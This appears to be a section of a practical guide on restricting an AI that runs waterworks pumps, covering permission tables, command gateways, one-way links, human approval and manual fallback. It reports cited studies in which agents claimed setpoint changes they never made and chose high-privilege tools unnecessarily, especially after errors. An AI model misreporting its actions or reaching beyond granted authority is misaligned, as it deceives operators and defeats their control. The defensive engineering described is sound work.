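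Computers can also check far more combinations than people can. A simulator that tested a thousand joint states a second would get through all 1,048,576 for one set of starting conditions in under 18 minutes. But if the people who build the simulator leave out the transfer valve, it will show a target of 3.5 metres as safe every time.

Hazards are particularly hard to imagine with AI because people tend to picture what an operator would do. A hazard study based on operators' habits would probably have missed the surprising ways Yokogawa's AI used its two valves. The team should therefore start from the commands the AI can give, including pointless ones, such as raising the target at night when nobody needs the water.

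## Limiting the AI's authority with the inventory

If a hazard study finds a command that could flood a road, the operator can often remove the AI's ability to send it. This applies the principle of least privilege, which gives each program or user only the access needed for its job. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes it among eight design principles for shared computers. Least privilege limits the damage from a mistake and leaves fewer programs or users to check when something goes wrong.

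Under refusal by default, the system lists what it permits and blocks everything else, because in any large system "some objects will be inadequately considered". If the operator instead lists only the commands the AI may not send, the AI is allowed to start a motor that nobody put on a drawing.

Mistakes in a list of permissions are also easier to catch, because they usually block something the AI needs and somebody notices within a day or so. Mistakes in a list of prohibitions usually allow something that should be blocked, which people won't notice during normal operation.

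Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about information, and blocking a command to a machine can hurt people in a way that refusing to open a file rarely does. If the AI can't raise the target depth before a hot afternoon, the town may run short of water. So for each permission, the operator has to decide what the equipment will do when a command doesn't get through. The controller at the waterworks holds its last target, which is fine as long as that target was sensible.

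A permission list can also be hard to read because access can be indirect. Saltzer and Schroeder explain that to find out whether a user called O'Hara can open a file, you have to check whether O'Hara has access, then whether O'Hara can change who has access, then whether O'Hara can change who may make that change. Similarly, an AI that has no access to the drain valve but can administer accounts could give itself access. Permissions over accounts, networks and controller programs should be removed first.

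### The permission table

Inspectors found 47 actuators at the larger waterworks, and the AI's account can write to 42 of them as installed. The AI needs only nine to do its job, which is to fill the tanks when electricity is cheap. The operator can remove the other 33 permissions, including the one for the drain valve.

Unneeded permissions are common elsewhere too. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis that found cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a code-sharing site, had more privilege than they needed. Neither figure comes from industrial equipment, but control systems that grant access per controller probably have the same problem.

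The nine remaining permissions need limits. A plain "yes" for the target depth would let the AI set it to zero, or to 40 metres in a tank 4 metres deep. The operator can turn each inventory entry into one or more rows like these:

| Actuator | Command | Range | Rate | Conditions | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main pump | Set target depth | 2.5–3.2 metres | Up to 0.2 metres per change, every 30 minutes at most | Depth sensors in both tanks working | Nobody, within these limits |
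| Main pump | Set target depth | Above 3.2, up to 3.5 metres | Once a night, ending 30 minutes after the transfer valve opens | Lower tank below 2.5 metres | Shift operator, each time |
| Transfer valve | None; opens by itself above 3.3 metres | – | – | – | – |
| Chlorine dosing pump | None; runs when the main pump runs | – | – | – | – |
| Drain valve | None | – | – | – | Staff operate it themselves |

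The first row stops at 3.2 metres to leave a margin below the level at which the transfer valve opens. The second row is based on the lower tank's size. When the lower tank is at 2.5 metres, it has room for another 75 cubic metres, which the valve would fill in 56 minutes if nobody drew any water. In 30 minutes, the valve adds 40 cubic metres. After the target drops back, the valve stays open for about three more minutes while the main tank drains to 3.3 metres, and the lower tank ends up at roughly 3.4 metres.

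The inventory lists the transfer valve and the dosing pump because the AI still moves both without sending them commands. Removing 33 permissions left its account able to write to nine actuators, but the AI can reach at least 11.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides least privilege for AI agents into five limits: which tools an agent has, whether it can use a tool that the current step doesn't need, what values it may pass to a tool, how much data comes back, and what authority it may give another agent. The inventory's range column sets the limit on values. A plant with several agents also needs the limit on giving authority to other agents. Otherwise, an agent without permission to move a valve could get another agent to move it.

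### A permission table on a working plant

Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, tried similar limits on a real air-handling plant at a Korean research institute, of the kind that keeps industrial rooms very dry. Agents built on language models changed its setpoints in 14 live runs. Every command went through one piece of software, which checked that:

1. the run allowed changes to that setpoint;
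2. the value was within range;
3. nobody on the staff had recently changed a setting;
4. the change met limits on step size, hourly change, cumulative change and the wait since the last change.

The software then wrote the value, read it back and logged the command. It logged the ones it blocked too.

It blocked 25 of the 61 commands it received. Fifteen were for a setpoint that the run didn't allow, nine exceeded the cumulative limit, and one was too large a step. Even with these limits, the agents brought the temperature or humidity into the target band in 12 of the 14 runs.

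The agents were less reckless than the number of blocked commands suggests. Joo and Kim told them the goal but not which setpoint they could use or what the limits were, so they had to find out by trying. Eleven of the 15 disallowed commands were for the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's documentation recommends adjusting together with another setpoint, so the agents were applying what they knew about the plant. An AI that understands a waterworks well may likewise try to use the transfer valve because it can see how the valve would help.

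In at least four runs, the agents reported setpoint changes they hadn't made. One agent reported five changes during 3 hours and 10 minutes in which it sent no commands, and it gave values it had supposedly read back for four of them. To find out what an AI did, an operator should use the log from the software that checks its commands rather than the AI's own account.

### Where to enforce the limits

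A limit can sit anywhere between the AI and the machinery. The table runs from the AI outwards.

| Place | Limit at the waterworks | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's tool list | The AI has a tool to set the target and none to open the drain | A general-purpose tool, such as one that runs scripts |
| User account | The supervisory system accepts nine values from the AI's account | A shared login, or a route that avoids the supervisory system |
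| Gateway | A device between the AI and the controller passes only listed commands | A second cable, or staff bypassing it during maintenance |
| Network zone | The AI's machine can contact the gateway but no controller | A wrong firewall rule, or a forgotten modem |
| Controller range check | The controller rejects targets above 3.5 metres | A program change, or a direct command to the pump |
| Hard-wired interlock | The float switch cuts power to the pump at 3.8 metres | A badly placed float, or a bridge left after a repair |
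| Local/remote switch | In "local", the controller can't start the pump | Someone leaving it in "remote" |
| Mechanical stop | A stop keeps the transfer valve from opening fully | Wear, or someone adjusting it |

A limit near the AI can take account of the task, but it doesn't stop commands that reach the machine by another route. A limit at the machine applies to commands from every route, but protects only that machine. Some local/remote switches physically disconnect the controller's wire, while others only send a signal to the controller, whose program may or may not act on it. The wiring diagram should show which kind is fitted.

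Mechanical limits can have side effects. Suppose a stop reduces the flow through the transfer valve from 80 to 20 cubic metres an hour. With both tanks at 3 metres at night, the lower tank would take two and a half hours to fill instead of 37 minutes. But if the pump failed to stop while the float switch was out of order, the main tank would overflow in 40 minutes instead of 3 hours and 40 minutes.

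### Why an instruction to the AI is not a limit

The table leaves out the simplest measure, which is to tell the AI what it may not do. Traditional security relies on parts that behave the same way every time. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that a language model doesn't, and that if a safeguard works 99% of the time, someone can exploit the other 1%. The AI could also break a rule without being attacked. If it made a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day, and followed the rule in 99% of them, it would break the rule about three times a day.

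Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, measured how often agents use more power than they need. In each of 544 simulated tasks, an agent had three low-privilege tools and three high-privilege ones, and any of the six could do the job. Six of the 11 models used a high-privilege tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of tasks. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in less than 10%.

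This got worse when the researchers made the low-privilege tools return temporary errors, such as a lost connection. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool immediately in only 5 tasks, after trying one low-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Instructions to prefer low privileges helped, but less once tools began to fail. Training worked better, but it only reduced the rate for one small model, Qwen3-8B, from about 65% to 27%.

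Newer models have replaced the ones in this test and may well do better. The tasks were artificial, and the "infrastructure" among them meant cloud computing and networked devices, not pumping stations. But connections to remote pumping stations do drop out. An AI that can't reach the main pump through its usual tool may try a tool with broader access if it has one, so the operator shouldn't leave such a tool available for convenience.

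*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) notes that most work on agents enforces least privilege outside the model. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) justifies this by pointing out that an agent can't misuse a credential it never receives, however clever it is. That argument holds only where using a device requires a credential, and many controllers accept commands without one.

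Permissions are easier to set for an infrastructure AI than for a general assistant. Christodorescu and colleagues describe how hard it is to set them for an agent whose task changes with every request, but a waterworks AI does much the same job every day, so the engineers can write its permissions once and review them carefully. The researchers also note that limits work best on commands with a clear meaning. "Set the target to 3.2 metres" is easy to check. If the AI instead works the SCADA screens with a mouse, the same command is a series of clicks, and a filter would have to determine what each one does.

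### Controllers that cannot identify the sender

Saltzer and Schroeder also require the system to check every request, including those during start-up, recovery and maintenance. To do this, the system must know who sent each request. A basic Modbus message gives the action and the address but contains no proof of who sent it, so an old controller treats a command from the AI the same as one from the shift operator. The infrastructure operator therefore has to limit the AI's authority outside the controller.

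CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* was published jointly with four other US government departments and agencies in April 2026. Under zero trust, a system checks each request against the sender's identity and circumstances, even if the sender is already inside the network. CISA warns that simply copying the office version into operational technology (OT) is "neither reasonable nor feasible". Most OT networks have no authentication, according to CISA, and many older systems need protection applied at a level above the device.

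A gateway can limit which commands reach a controller. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026) describes one, placed in front of an old controller, that decides separately who may connect and which commands may pass. The second decision is necessary because a supplier who connects only to monitor the equipment has the same session as one who connects to change it. The gateway blocks Modbus functions 5, 6, 15 and 16, which write to coils and registers. If it can't interpret a message or can't reach the controller, it closes the connection.

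Modbus has other functions that write, including 22 and 23, so blocking only those four would still let some writes through. Listing the functions that may pass and blocking the rest is safer. For the waterworks AI, the gateway could allow function 6, which writes one register, for the nine addresses in the permission table. If the target depth is in centimetres, the gateway would accept values from 250 to 320 and hold values above 320 and up to 350 for the operator.

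The gateway has to be the only path from the AI to the controller. If the AI's machine also has a cable to the pump house switch, the old controller will accept commands from there too. The gateway also needs protection and regular updates. In principles for connecting OT, published in January with seven partner agencies, UK NCSC (2026) calls such devices high-value targets and advises against using obsolete products for security controls. A range check in a twenty-year-old controller still helps against an AI's mistakes, but the site shouldn't rely on it alone.

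Some newer controllers can enforce much of the permission table themselves. CISA suggests setting read and write permissions for individual data points within a controller, so the AI could write the target depth but only read the drain valve's position. CISA also wants changes to zero trust policies to go through the same engineering, safety and operational reviews as changes to the plant. That would prevent an office administrator from widening the AI's range without those reviews.

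### One-way connections

The safest connection for an AI that only reads and advises is one that can't carry a command back. In its December 2025 guidance, CISA recommends moving data out of OT through one-way transfers and staging areas that keep an audit record. The UK NCSC describes copying the historian's readings in one direction to a separate zone, where office systems query the copy.

A data diode enforces one-way traffic in hardware, so a wrong setting can't reverse it. This is the one network limit that doesn't depend on the inventory, because the AI has no route through the diode to any of the 47 listed actuators or to any the inventory missed. The AI can still affect them if staff follow its advice.

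An AI can set target depths even over an "outbound-only" connection. The UK NCSC wants the OT side to open every connection, so that the site has no open port waiting for outsiders, but an open connection can carry data both ways. If a program in the pump house contacts the AI every five minutes and collects a new target, the firewall log shows only outbound connections even though the AI is running the pump. Whoever compiles the inventory has to check which way commands travel as well as which side opens the connection.

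The UK NCSC advises that monitoring, analytics and business systems should have no direct control over operational technology assets, so a planning AI in the head office shouldn't send a schedule straight to the pumps. The NCSC's principles are goals rather than minimum requirements, but an operator who departs from them should be able to explain why.

### Human approval

Requiring a person's approval applies another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, that a lock needing two keys is safer than a lock needing one. The approval adds protection only if it is independent of the AI. At the waterworks, the approval screen should show the exact command, along with depths read directly from the sensors in both tanks. If it shows only the AI's explanation, a false report like those in Joo and Kim's runs could mislead the approver.

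Approval requests also have to be rare enough for people to think about each one. If each of the nine permissions produced a request every five minutes, the shift would face 2,592 a day, or one every 33 seconds. People would soon approve them without reading them. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends that an agent pause for approval before critical or irreversible actions. That suits the permission in the second row of the permission table, which produces at most one request a night.

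They also recommend that an agent write its whole plan first and then receive only the tool it needs for each step. This gives the operator a definite plan to review, which could be a single page for a night's pumping. But a plan made at 10 p.m. may be wrong by 2 a.m. if a main bursts, so the operator's approval should lapse when conditions change, for example if the town's water use rises well above the forecast.

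Del Rosario and colleagues allow the checker to be a second language model. Using one for a safety decision would conflict with the December 2025 guidance. CISA wants language models kept out of such decisions because AI can produce plausible but false information and may not be reliable enough for critical choices. At the waterworks, a language model should have no permission to change an alarm limit, bypass an interlock, reset the safety system or approve any of these actions.

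If nobody answers a request, it is usually safest to leave the target where it is. That can sometimes cause harm, so the request should state what will happen without the change and how soon.

### Returning to manual control

CISA also tells operators to make sure they can return any process that uses AI to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should set performance and safety thresholds for switching back, and their incident plans should cover how to bypass or replace the AI.

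The controller can already hold a fixed depth without the AI, so the waterworks needs few additions. Engineers could add a timer that restores the target to 3 metres if no valid command arrives for 15 minutes. The timer should run on the controller, because if it ran on the AI's machine, one crash could stop both. A separate switch in the control room should let staff disconnect the AI at any time without logging in.

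If the controller fails too, people have to run the pump by hand. The UK NCSC asks whether a site has a clear and tested procedure for this. CISA warns that staff can lose manual skills by relying on AI, and recommends that they practise using other evidence, such as a separate sensor or their own senses. The waterworks could switch the AI off for one shift a month and have someone read the depth from a gauge on the tank. This would also show whether any equipment had come to depend on the AI unnoticed.

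Emergency accounts bypass the permission table, so the AI must not be able to read their passwords or log in with them. CISA calls emergency access "non-negotiable" and suggests accounts that last only a short time and leave a full audit trail. The UK NCSC wants any attempt to use one to raise the highest level of alarm.

### Inventory first or isolation first

Official guidance mostly favours finishing the inventory before granting authority. CISA tells organisations to begin zero trust with a comprehensive asset inventory, and the UK NCSC requires a definitive view of the site to assess a new connection. This order makes sense because nobody can choose nine permissions out of 42 without knowing what the 42 do, or understand the 3.2-metre limit without knowing about the transfer valve.

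The argument for isolating first is that an inventory takes months and may never be complete. A boundary can be much quicker to build, and it blocks commands to equipment on the other side whether or not anyone has listed it. This applies refusal by default to a whole site. The UK NCSC calls the boundary the primary defence against external threats, because so much OT is hard to update or replace.

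Isolating the AI requires finding every connection from the machines it runs on. That list is far shorter than the list of every cable, radio and modem leaving the waterworks, which staff would need to isolate the entire site and which is a large part of the inventory. People can still get the shorter list wrong, as Anthropic did with its test machines. A new AI should therefore start behind a boundary with no way to send commands. Staff can then complete the inventory and open one permission at a time.

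The operator can check the inventory when each permission is first used. With people at both tanks, clear of the machinery, the operator can move the target through its permitted range and record everything that starts, stops or opens. This should reveal the dosing pump but will miss any device that responds only at a certain hour or in an emergency.

An AI that already runs equipment is harder to isolate. CISA cautions that aggressively isolating OT systems can disrupt critical processes and cause safety incidents. The operator could first return the AI to giving advice and have staff enter the values it recommends by hand while the inventory continues. If the inventory has shown that the AI can cause serious harm and that nothing would stop it, the operator should cut the AI's connection as soon as the plant can run safely without the AI.

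Isolation doesn't keep the AI from operating unlisted equipment inside the boundary. If the main pump's starter also runs a mixer that nobody recorded, every start command the gateway permits for the pump also starts the mixer. A boundary doesn't stop water from carrying an effect from one tank to another, and an unrecorded radio can create a connection across it. The UK NCSC notes that a radio link may be missing from network diagrams and still form part of the network's edge, and CISA describes segmentation alone as "not foolproof".

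Limits also make the AI less useful. In Joo and Kim's temperature task, the agent had to warm a room by 0.6°C. The cumulative limit of 3 degrees on the supply air let the room warm by only about half a degree, enough to enter the target band but not to reach its middle. One run ended after the agent kept asking for more and the software blocked five commands in a row.

At the waterworks, the AI can shift 50 cubic metres of pumping to cheaper hours if it can set the target anywhere between 2.5 and 3.5 metres. Capping the target at 3.2 metres reduces that to 35 cubic metres. If the loss is too expensive, the operator could fit a float switch in the lower tank that closes the transfer valve before the tank is full. The AI could then use the whole range without anyone's approval, provided the main tank's float switch works when the valve is shut.
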